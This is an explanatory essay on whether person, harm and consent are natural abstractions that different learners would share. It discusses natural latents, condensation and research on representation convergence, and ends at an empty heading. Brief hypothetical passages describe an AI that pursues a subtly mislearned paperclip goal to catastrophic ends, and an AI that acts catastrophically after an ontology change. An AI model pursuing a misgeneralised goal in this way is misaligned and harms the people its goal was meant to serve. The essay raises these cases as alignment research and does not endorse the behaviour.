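# Whether Person, Harm and Consent Are Natural Abstractions

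## What would it mean for a moral category to be a natural abstraction?

People use a few moral categories to sort much of what happens around them. They treat some beings as persons and others as things, count some events as harms, and distinguish an operation the patient agreed to from the same operation without consent. Would an alien make the same distinctions, or a machine that learned about the world by some route other than human conversation? One answer is that the categories are efficient summaries of how the world works, so any capable learner would arrive at them, much as it would arrive at the number three. The opposite answer is that they reflect the biology and history of one species and have no stable counterpart in other kinds of mind.

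A sealed box of air illustrates the vocabulary of this debate. The box holds an enormous number of molecules, but an observer who wants to know whether the lid will blow off needs only the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas. Replacing a description of every molecule, which would be far too long to write down, with these three numbers is compression. Temperature is also a latent variable, a quantity that the observer infers and uses to explain observations without observing it directly. The observer sees only the mercury rising in a thermometer. The observer's world model is the internal structure that produces the predictions, and the model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses. Two observers of the same box can both predict well with different ontologies, one made of molecules with positions and velocities, the other of a gas with a temperature.

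Whether moral categories are natural abstractions depends partly on how much they resemble temperature. A learner that watches people might infer a variable much like harm or consent, because its predictions would be poor without one.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The best-known argument for the optimistic answer comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed that a natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world that many different learners would form, because the world's structure makes it useful for prediction.

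The gas example shows why one might believe this. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows, until chaos has wiped out all information except the conserved quantities. These quantities are all that anyone could use to predict the gas a short time later. Wentworth says in *The Plan* (2025) that it makes no difference whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

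The general condition is easy to write down. Let X be some chunk of the world and Y anything far away from it, in space, in time or in the chain of causes. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who already knows the summary f(X) would predict Y no better by learning the remaining details of X. A gear contains a vast number of vibrating atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox, so the angle is f(X). Wentworth later used what he calls natural latents to state more exactly when such a summary translates from one model to another.

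Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims, which can fail separately. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind. His evidence is the ordinary success of science. Billions of things, including the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth expected work on this claim to produce theorems, though in 2021 he was not sure what form they should take. Human-compatibility is the claim that people already use these summaries in everyday thought and language. He proposed checking this by running detailed simulations of realistic systems, computing which information matters at a distance, and seeing whether the results include anything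 a human would recognise.

For moral categories, much of the risk that the hypothesis fails lies in human-compatibility. The physical world could abstract well, and every learner could arrive at the same abstractions, without consent being one of them. In the slides for his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth applies the hypothesis to "most human concepts", which leaves room for person, harm and consent to be exceptions.

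*Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), adds a less obvious requirement, that the summaries learners use should be roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed of rotation, its temperature, or some weighted sum of the two. If every weighting worked equally well, there would be a continuous range of slightly different concepts, and two learners would have no reason to settle on the same one. Consent seems vulnerable to this problem. Agreement under mild pressure and with most of the facts shades into agreement under heavy pressure with almost none of them, and it is not obvious that there is a natural boundary between them.

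The phrase "many kinds of mind" covers only some possible minds. Chan and colleagues report Wentworth's working answer to which ones it covers as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That would include brains and artificial neural networks, since evolution and training both make small improvements to systems of many parts. It leaves out a mind that somebody designed whole, with whatever concepts the designer liked.

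However, the hypothesis allows a category to be a natural abstraction even if it did not exist before people. Chan and colleagues think cars are probably a natural abstraction in the same way as trees, although philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds. Natural kinds are categories that match real divisions in the world and do not depend on convention. So the fact that humans invented consent forms is only weak evidence against consent being a natural abstraction.

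### A weaker claim, from biology

Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors, but they evolved very similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (LessWrong, May 2026), Jan Kulveit proposed that concepts converge in the same way. On his account, learners form similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, have similar goals, and have a limited range of solutions.

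Some of the pressures are close to universal. Computation uses energy in any physical system, so every learner benefits from compression. At atomic precision, an apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, but a position, a momentum and a few other numbers often suffice to describe it. Kulveit therefore expects the idea of a solid body to appear in animal brains, human brains and even video-compression software.

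But the shape of a shark also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one and look nothing like sharks. Kulveit draws a parallel with an experiment by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels pictures of apples as people would, but pixel changes that people barely notice can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each picture at several resolutions at once. The attacks that still worked on these classifiers made changes that a person would also find meaningful. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, an attack added a dark contour and reused the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit takes this to mean that learners trained on pictures from the internet converge on the human-like concept of a mountain, but only if a particular constraint applies to how they work.

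A convergent abstraction is one that learners share because they face similar data and pressures, whether or not it reflects the structure of the world. Most of the evidence that abstractions are natural fits the weaker claim that they are convergent equally well, since similar learners might agree only because they are similar.

One reader of the post found the distinction unclear. They replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, and that a hypothesis requiring learners to share more than this loses the strength that made the original interesting. That reply seems fair for apples but is less reassuring for harm, where the shared pressures might include having a body that can be injured or needing the goodwill of neighbours. Another reader observed that human moral instincts look like adaptations to life as an intelligent primate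 that cooperates in large groups, mostly with non-relatives. Intelligent insects that lived socially as ants do might not arrive at the same idea of good.

### The parochial view

On the parochial view, these categories depend on the particular biology, history or interests of the group that uses them, and are not needed for prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued for this in *Unnatural Categories* with two imaginary poisons. One withers a kidney, and people would call it dangerous but not fatal, since a human can live on the remaining kidney. The other destroys most of the brain but leaves a body that a hospital can keep breathing, and people would call it fatal. Both poisons destroy an organ, and Yudkowsky argued that predicting what happens inside the body does not require a distinction between them. People make one because they care so much more about brains.

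This dependence spreads from one word to another. Whether a poison is lethal depends on whether the victim is dead, which after severe brain damage depends on whether a person is still there. Yudkowsky's real-life example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with catastrophic brain damage whose life support was disputed nationally. A scan could show the state of her cortex and a DNA test could show that she was human, but neither could settle whether to count her as a person unless people had already agreed on which facts mattered. Yudkowsky called a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it, and he expected most of the things people value for their own sake to be unnatural in this sense. He did not think this made such categories worthless, and he saw moral argument as the way people draw and redraw their boundaries.

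Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, defends a milder version (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). There may be many workable ways to divide up reality, and what stands out to humans reflects human needs and human brains. Some concepts make sense only inside a practice, so nobody would form the concept of a chess pawn before chess existed. But Del Rivo thinks an advanced AI that had learned to pick out dogs and chairs would probably keep using roughly the human concepts, even as its physics became very strange. Del Rivo lists people alongside chairs and trees. That seems right for "human being", which an observer can mostly apply by looking, but much more doubtful for "person" in the sense that troubled the Schiavo family.

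Yudkowsky's poison examples are a problem for the idea that "fatal" or "person" can be learned from physiology alone. They are less of a problem if the learner has to predict human behavior. To predict which poisonings will lead to a funeral and a murder trial, a learner needs to represent where humans draw these lines, however it would classify brains itself.

### Which learners are meant to agree?

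Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different learners in mind. A claim's scope of convergence is the set of learners the claim covers, and this section distinguishes four such scopes.

| Scope of convergence | An example | What the learner has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| All that predict the physical world | A forecaster of weather or orbits | Matter and energy |
| All that predict agents | A distant observer of animals or people | What beings with goals will do |
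| All that live among agents | A member of any society, human or not | How others will respond to its own acts |
| All that learn from human data | A language model that learned from text | What people say and write |

Kulveit makes comparable guesses about visiting aliens. If they share only our physics, he expects them to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causation and approximate objects. If they also live at a similar scale and act in similar surroundings, he adds agents, tools, boundaries and markets. He expects them to have concepts of money, smiles and promises only if they study Earth or learn from human data. Consent seems to belong in this last group, with promises.

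Harm is probably not a natural abstraction for learners that only predict the physical world. A model of the atmosphere can forecast a hurricane in detail without any variable that distinguishes flattening a town from flattening a sandbank.

A learner that predicts agents has more use for a concept like harm. Animals and people flee certain states, guard against them and fight whoever brings them about. A single variable, roughly how far a change sets back what a being is trying to do, would summarise a lot of that behaviour. This variable is only related to harm, though. It doesn't settle whether a betrayal that the victim never discovers is harmful, and it wrongly counts the next dose as harmless to an addict who is trying very hard to get it. A learner that lives among agents also has a reason to track who caused the setback, since retaliation falls on the culprit. A learner that absorbs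 human text has to handle the word "harm" as doctors, insurers and judges use it. The claim that learners share the concept of harm is close to true for this last group, whatever turns out about the others. That may not make the concept natural, since human data already contain it and the learners may agree because they copied from the same source.

A result that holds for a wide set of learners also holds for any set inside it, but not the other way round. (The sets nest only roughly, since a model trained only on text has human data but has never lived among people.) So, as Chan and colleagues point out, similarities between human minds are weak evidence about minds in general, and psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against universality. If even humans did not share a category, it would be hard to believe that all other minds did.

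### Having the concept and caring about it

A learner may form one of these categories without caring about what it picks out. A con artist uses his understanding of consent to know what to fake, and a skilled torturer understands harm. A reader of Kulveit's post distinguished instincts, which determine what someone is motivated to do, from concepts, which determine how someone sorts the world. Humans, for example, have the concepts of a complete egoist and a complete altruist without being either.

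The same gap appears when engineers think about building such a mind. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a route in which they first get a system whose world model represents human values accurately enough, then build a simpler mechanism around it that targets this representation. The second step is still needed after the first succeeds. One reader of Wentworth's 2025 update added that giving a machine a mind built like a human one would make it more likely to contain human value concepts, but would not make anyone better able to direct the machine toward them.

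The concept still matters to anyone who wants to state an AI's values in these words. An instruction to avoid harming people refers to whatever "harm" and "people" correspond to in the AI's world model. Yudkowsky imagined someone who teaches an AI to recognise paperclips, with staples and glue sticks as near misses, until it agrees with the teacher on every test. The teacher then makes paperclips its goal. Much later the AI considers molecule-sized paperclip shapes, which never came up in training, and fills the universe with them. The teacher, on reflection, would have said that those were not paperclips. The mismatch would do little damage in ordinary use, since anyone can check whether a clip holds paper, but it becomes serious when the concept is the AI's goal. A reader of the essay remarked that a goal has to convey the concept with all its shades of grey, whereas a description only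 has to fit the cases that exist.

If moral concepts are natural and roughly discrete, this danger shrinks, because a learner that has nearly the right concept probably has the right one. If they are only convergent, human and machine ideas of goodness could agree in a very large number of cases and still diverge under strong optimisation, as in the example of the apple and the toaster. Kulveit writes that he does not know which is the case. In their *Dialogue* of January 2026, davidad and Gabriel Alfour disagreed about whether a natural abstraction of good has appeared at all.

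Even a good match might not last. Del Rivo describes an AI that has a sound safety property and then undergoes an ontology change, in which one set of basic things and properties replaces another. The AI stops believing that human beings really exist and then does "something really weird (and potentially catastrophic)".

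## When can two learners be sure of sharing a concept?

Two learners can make identical predictions about the world while using quite different concepts. Because of this problem, which W. V. O. Quine made famous, even an alien that predicts people's behavior well may have no concept like "person" or "harm". Human concepts nevertheless match well enough for language to work. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions, mediation and redundancy, that guarantee such a match, and proves that no weaker conditions are enough without further assumptions about the learners.

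### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob, who could be people, aliens or machines, both observe X₁ and X₂. In a box of gas, X₁ might be the state of the molecules at one end and X₂ the state at the other. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. But Alice explains what she sees with a latent variable A (a latent, for short), and Bob uses a latent B. Alice wants to know whether A can be worked out from B, whichever latent Bob uses.

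A latent L satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other for anyone who knows L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

A loaded die is a simple case. If the first hundred rolls include forty sixes, an observer should expect many sixes in the next hundred. But an observer who already knows exactly how the die is loaded learns nothing about the second hundred from the first, because the loading accounts for the whole connection between them.

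L satisfies redundancy if either observation is enough to recover it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bicycle. A latent can meet one condition and fail the other. The loading of a die mediates between two single rolls, but nobody could recover it from one roll. The bicycle's colour shows in every patch, but if the photographer moved the camera, the patches also share a blur that the colour does not account for.

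Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent, and their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Redundancy holds because even a small chunk of gas contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature everywhere. Mediation holds because chaotic collisions scramble everything else, so once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk give no further information about a distant chunk.

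Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, and entropy measures how far they fall short. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(L) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p runs over the probabilities of L's possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, and a variable whose value is certain has zero. The conditional entropy H(L | X₁) is the uncertainty about L that remains, on average, for someone who has seen X₁. Redundancy holds exactly if H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂) are both zero, and to within an error ε_red if neither exceeds ε_red. The error in mediation, ε_med, is the number of bits that someone who knows L can learn about X₂ from X₁.

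### From one learner's latent to another's

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Let M be a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent once the value of M is fixed. Let R be a redundant latent, meaning that an observer can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. For any fixed value of M, the two computations of R are independent, yet they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, just as two people tossing separate coins will eventually get different results unless both coins always land the same way up. So R has a single value for each value of M, and anyone who knows M can work out R.

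The approximate version puts a ceiling on the uncertainty that M leaves about R:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The three errors come from dividing the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known into the part X₁ would resolve and the part it would not. By redundancy, at most ε_red would remain after seeing X₁. The part X₁ would resolve is either something X₂ also reveals, which mediation limits to ε_med, or something about R that X₂ lacks, which redundancy limits to another ε_red.

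Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches give the same majority. One batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Mediation is exact because the batches are independent given the bias, so knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

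If Alice's latent A is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent B mediates, because the theorem assumes that each learner's latents fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are connected. Therefore B determines A, and Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks. If B is also natural, A determines B as well, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling.

The result also runs in the other direction. Suppose Alice's latent mediates but she cannot recover it from X₁ alone. Bob might simply use X₁ as his latent. This would be an odd way to model anything, but it passes the test, since someone who knows X₁ has no uncertainty left about X₁ for X₂ to be correlated with. Alice could not then recover A from B. Bob might equally well use X₂. To be safe against both possibilities, she needs a latent that she can recover from either observation, which is redundancy. So, given that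 A mediates, Alice has her guarantee if and only if A is natural. (The theorem has to assume mediation. Otherwise A could be a constant, which anybody can translate because it carries no information.)

Any learner that correctly predicts two distant chunks of the gas in the box, and can explain why they are correlated, must have a model from which the temperature can be calculated. The learner might track the average energy of a molecule or keep an enormous list of the molecules' velocities.

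### An injury and a private state of mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Alice's first latent is whether a person has a bodily injury, say a broken ankle. Half the people she sees have one, so the latent has an entropy of 1 bit. She can look at the person's gait or at a scan, each wrong 1% of the time. Her second latent is whether someone was privately willing to do what they did, again with even odds. The signs are what the person said at the time and how they behaved afterwards, each wrong 20% of the time. In both cases the errors are independent of each other, so mediation is exact.

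| | Bodily injury | Private willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gait, scan | Words, later conduct |
| Error rate of each | 1% | 20% |
| How often the two agree | 98% | 68% |
| Uncertainty left by one observation | 0.08 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Ceiling on the uncertainty left by Bob's latent | 0.16 bits | 1.44 bits |

Injury is close to being a natural latent. Whatever latent Bob uses to explain why limps and bad scans go together, knowing it leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about Alice's question of whether there is an injury. Someone who guessed "injured" or "not injured" from Bob's latent would be wrong at most about 8% of the time, even if Bob had never heard of ankles.

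The ceiling of 1.44 bits is useless for willingness, because that latent has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. The actual uncertainty can also be large. If Bob tracked only what people say, as a learner interested in keeping records of agreements might, his latent would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about willingness. Alice therefore cannot be sure that Bob's model contains willingness, even though his predictions about words and conduct are exactly as good as hers.

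More evidence could change this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a die's bias, which no single roll reveals, becomes nearly a natural latent when 1,000 rolls are split into two batches of 500. Alice could likewise collect 26 signs of willingness and split them into two batches of 13. If each sign is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority in a batch is wrong less than 1% of the time. Willingness is then about as recoverable as the injury.

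However, independence is a demanding condition for signs of willingness. Fear may lead someone to say yes and to act afterwards as though nothing was wrong. Both signs are then misleading, and willingness doesn't fully explain the correlation between them. A latent variable that did would have to include the fear. Adding more signs of the same sort doesn't help, because fear could make even 26 of them misleading. Whatever a theory of consent should say about agreement under pressure, willingness will probably be harder to isolate statistically than a fracture.

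### What the theorem takes for granted

Alice and Bob have to agree exactly about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always in this agreement. Two learners whose predictions are very close, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, can have drastically different natural latents. It isn't clear how often realistic learners differ in a way that causes this. But the machine people most want to understand, one that predicts human conduct much better than they do, would not satisfy the assumption of exact agreement.

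The learners can also agree on something false. Mediation has to hold within each learner's own model, so two astrologers with the same mistaken account of how birthdays relate to temperament could share a natural latent. The theorem could therefore explain a shared moral concept without showing that the concept reflects the world.

Alice and Bob must also divide their observations in the same way. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint. If an observer records each particle's position, the information about which side they are on is redundant, because either position reveals it. A physicist could describe the pair just as completely by their centre of mass and the gap between them, but then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the redundancy is gone. One reply is that physics gives a reason to prefer some divisions over others. Things mostly affect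 what is near them, so it is reasonable to treat separate regions of space and time as separate observations. This supports treating a limp and a scan as separate observations, and perhaps words and later conduct too. But a learner that recorded a signed form and the operation that followed as a single event would have only one observation where Alice has two.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that translation is possible in principle. Wentworth and Lorell say that the learners must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The theorem measures how much information a latent contains and doesn't account for the effort of extracting it. An encrypted file contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key can't read it. And because Bob's latent may be far richer than Alice's, he might never compute hers. He could have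 a complete model of how bones carry weight, from which anyone could work out who has a fracture, without ever using a variable for fractures.

Finally, a concept that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions may still translate perfectly well. The theorem covers every possible Bob, including one whose only latent is a transcript of what people said. A real Bob might have had the same experiences as Alice, and if so, he may well track willingness as she does. Evidence for this would have to come from facts about Bob, such as how he learned or measurements of his internal states.

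### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) approaches the same question through efficient description. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it bears on, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep the fetched pile as small as possible, however much storage or thinking that takes.

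Eisenstat's scheme favors putting whatever several answers have in common into a separate notebook. Someone asking about both fluid mechanics and population growth needs differential equations for each, and a separate notebook lets them retrieve that material only once. Ordinary compression instead makes the whole collection as short as possible, which usually means nobody can read any of it without unpacking all of it.

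*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen from two in that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". If the only notebooks are one for each word, a clerk answering a visitor's question about two words must read 4 bits, because both notebooks include the topic. If the topic has a separate notebook, the clerk reads only 3 bits, which is the minimum possible. If the topic is filed under only two of the three words, the clerk still reads it twice for some questions, so on this account a concept needs the right scope as well as the right content.

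Eisenstat proved that any two filing systems that do nearly as well as possible must roughly correspond. If both systems are perfect, each concept in one, taken together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that Wentworth and Lorell's agreement result for natural latents is a special case of this theorem, which extends it from one shared latent to a hierarchy of concepts. But condensation has a similar weakness, since in a perfect condensation a single observation must be enough to determine every concept that bears on it.

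In the invented example, Alice's filing system has a shared notebook for the latent, willingness, and one notebook for each sign, which records whether that sign was misleading. The alternative is to file the two signs separately, without the latent. The clerk then has to read the following number of bits.

| Filing system | Question about one sign | Question about both signs |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, with a shared notebook | 1.08 | 1.16 |
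| Injury, signs filed separately | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Willingness, with a shared notebook | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Willingness, signs filed separately | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Using the concept of injury adds very little work to answering a question about one sign and saves a great deal on a question about both. Using the concept of willingness adds work to both kinds of question, so a desk that only answered questions about these two signs would be better off without it. With four or more signs, answering a question about all of them takes less work with the concept than without it. A learner may therefore have no use for willingness when it sees people briefly, but find it quite useful when it follows the same people through many connected choices.

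Eisenstat is working on a version of the theory for concepts that can be detected only across many observations. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes "almost perfect condensation", in which any sufficiently large set of relevant observations must reveal a concept, but a single observation need not. His example is a collection of loaded dice, where an observer sees only the sums of several rolls. Two such systems match one to one if the concepts in each bear on clearly different sets of observations. Otherwise, a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other. That could be a realistic picture of translation between moral vocabularies, where translating one word often takes two or three. But Eisenstat says he would like examples less artificial than dice, and nobody has yet shown that data about human conduct meets his conditions.

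Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists several other limitations. Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Like the natural latents theorem, the theory ignores how much computation is needed. It also depends on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every tagged notebook, and Demski finds these rules hard to justify except by the results they produce. Kirchner has computed condensation scores for features of small language models but has not tested whether two systems that score well agree.

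Which concepts learners must share also depends on who chooses the questions they have to answer. If people often ask whether somebody was really willing, as a judge or a worried friend might, then willingness is one of the answers a learner has to supply, and it needs no further justification. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective and prefers to look for what learners have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski observes that the mathematics does not reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of concepts. However, it does so only after someone has chosen the questions.

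### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea of natural abstractions on the grounds that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. A system that sees through a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and someone who has never come across a laptop will not have the concept of one. Similarly, no number of lectures on Bulgarian history would teach a tarantula what Bulgaria is.

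The essay's main example is a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. A second player, identical in every other way, scores points for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. If their programs have to be short, the first player will probably form the concepts of top and bottom half, and the second the concepts of middle and rim. Without a length limit, a player could memorise what to do for each pixel instead of forming these concepts. The essayist concludes that we should expect learners' concepts to match only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With that many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

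In his reply to the essay, Wentworth accepted only part of this. He agreed that learners need to be in mostly the same environment, but said that different senses matter less as learners become more capable. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but formed useful concepts of both once they had the instruments. (Another reader mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and still learned to speak.) Wentworth also said that learners should not need similar constraints or goals, and that a failure to converge when these differ would be strong evidence against his hypothesis. He added, however, that the goals and surroundings must reward general-purpose ability and that the learner must acquire it.

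His reason is that reasoning has to use the natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct, though a weaker learner may use only some of them. A learner could in principle avoid summarising anything by simulating every particle or learning from exponentially more data, but this would be inefficient. It could also use a bad summary and be wrong. General ability matters because an agent often finds out late what it needs to achieve. For example, someone playing an unfamiliar board game without knowing how to win still has reason to learn how the pieces work.

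This is a good answer for temperature, because a gas is so chaotic that even someone who cared about only one particular molecule would soon have nothing better than the usual summary. The pixel game has no chaos, and its halves and rims come entirely from the scoring rules, so it is a poor model of a gas, though it may be a better model of morality. The condition about general ability also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any failure to converge to a learner that was not yet capable enough. The essayist made a similar complaint, that people readily agreed that many systems do not share concepts but did not treat this as evidence. Alex Altair, a researcher whose conversation with the essayist prompted the essay, suggested a more precise version of the claim, in which small changes in a learner's goals might produce only small changes in its concepts,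 and only enormously different goals would produce very different ones. Nobody in the discussion knew of any work that had established this.

The natural latents theorem places no conditions on a learner's goals. If Bob predicts gaits and scans as Alice does, and can explain the connection between them, the theorem applies whether he wants to heal people or hurt them. But his goals do affect whether he models gaits and scans at all. A learner with no interest in bodies could lack the concept of injury without contradicting the theorem.

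Another reader changed the game by putting both players on the same board. The first player still gets no points for a black square in the middle, but the pixels it has set keep changing, and it will predict those changes badly until it works out what the second player is doing, which requires the concepts of middle and rim. The essayist had dismissed the similar case of humans learning to read the dance that honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar, because people learn it only if they set out to understand bees. But a learner that lives among humans cannot ignore them as easily as most people can ignore bees, because human refusals and complaints will interfere with whatever it is trying to do.

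## Do trained models come to represent the world in the same way?

Researchers can get some idea of which concepts a trained neural network uses by giving it a photograph or a sentence and recording how active each artificial neuron in a chosen layer becomes. These numbers are the network's representation of the input. If networks trained on very different data have similar representations, then learners converge in practice, even if they don't meet the exact conditions of the natural latents theorem.

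*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are shadows of the same event, so a model that learns enough from photographs and another that learns enough from text should both end up representing that event.

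The hypothesis claims both that all capable models represent the world alike and that what they share reflects reality. These claims differ in the same way that a convergent abstraction differs from a natural one, and measurements of similarity bear mainly on the first. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic reading unmotivated.

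### How to compare two models

Researchers measure how similarly each network represents different inputs, then compare these similarities across networks. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities". Researchers don't compare activations neuron by neuron because the twelfth neuron in one network doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another.

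For each model, they draw up a table K whose entry K(i, j) is large when the representations of inputs i and j point in similar directions. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry. It first centers each table, so that its rows and columns average zero, and then computes

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. The other main measure looks only at nearest neighbors. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k inputs closest to input i in each model, the score is the average over all inputs of

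|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

This is the share of neighbors that the two models have in common. The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example.

| Distance from "dog" to | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "wolf" | 1 | 1 |
| "cat" | 2 | 8 |
| "jellyfish" | 9 | 9 |

Both models rank the animals in the same order by distance from "dog", so its nearest neighbors are the same in each. But "cat" is very close to "dog" in model A and almost as far away as "jellyfish" in model B.

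Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia pages and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the examples it represented as similar matched those of the image models. The match score was still only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

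They also gave reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so a model that learns to do more has fewer to choose from. Larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. For an idealised world, they proved a stronger result about learners that work out which observations tend to occur close together. Up to a constant, these learners come to measure the similarity of a and b as

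log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

which compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions arrive at the same table, because both are tracking the same events.

However, the proof assumes that each picture and each caption identifies its event completely. This is a stronger condition than redundancy, which requires only that each observation reveal the latent variable. A caption that mentions a dog but not its breed violates the assumption.

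### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated models can get a high CKA score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of neurons in a layer to inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, their scores could rise without any convergence. The neighbor measure depends much less on layer width. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbors each, the score expected by chance is about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

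Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and counted a real score only to the extent that it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before this correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

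But this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbor measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two. Their global measure that ignores distances finds the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that two models share. Agreement on links generally rose with capability, even after the correction. The rise flattened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match, and the same happened when they added distances to the neighbor measure. On their account, models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

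In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) disputed both conclusions. The shortest network always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of those that image and language models shared. The new global measure therefore largely duplicated the local one. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the best match across layers. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the corrected and uncorrected trends ran in the same direction.

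The evidence that models place the same items near each other has held up fairly well, but whether they also converge on the distances between items is unresolved. For moral categories, shared neighbors may be enough to settle which events count as harms, while distances could matter more for how bad each harm is. Two learners might therefore agree on which events are harms but not on how bad they are.

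### How fine is the agreement?

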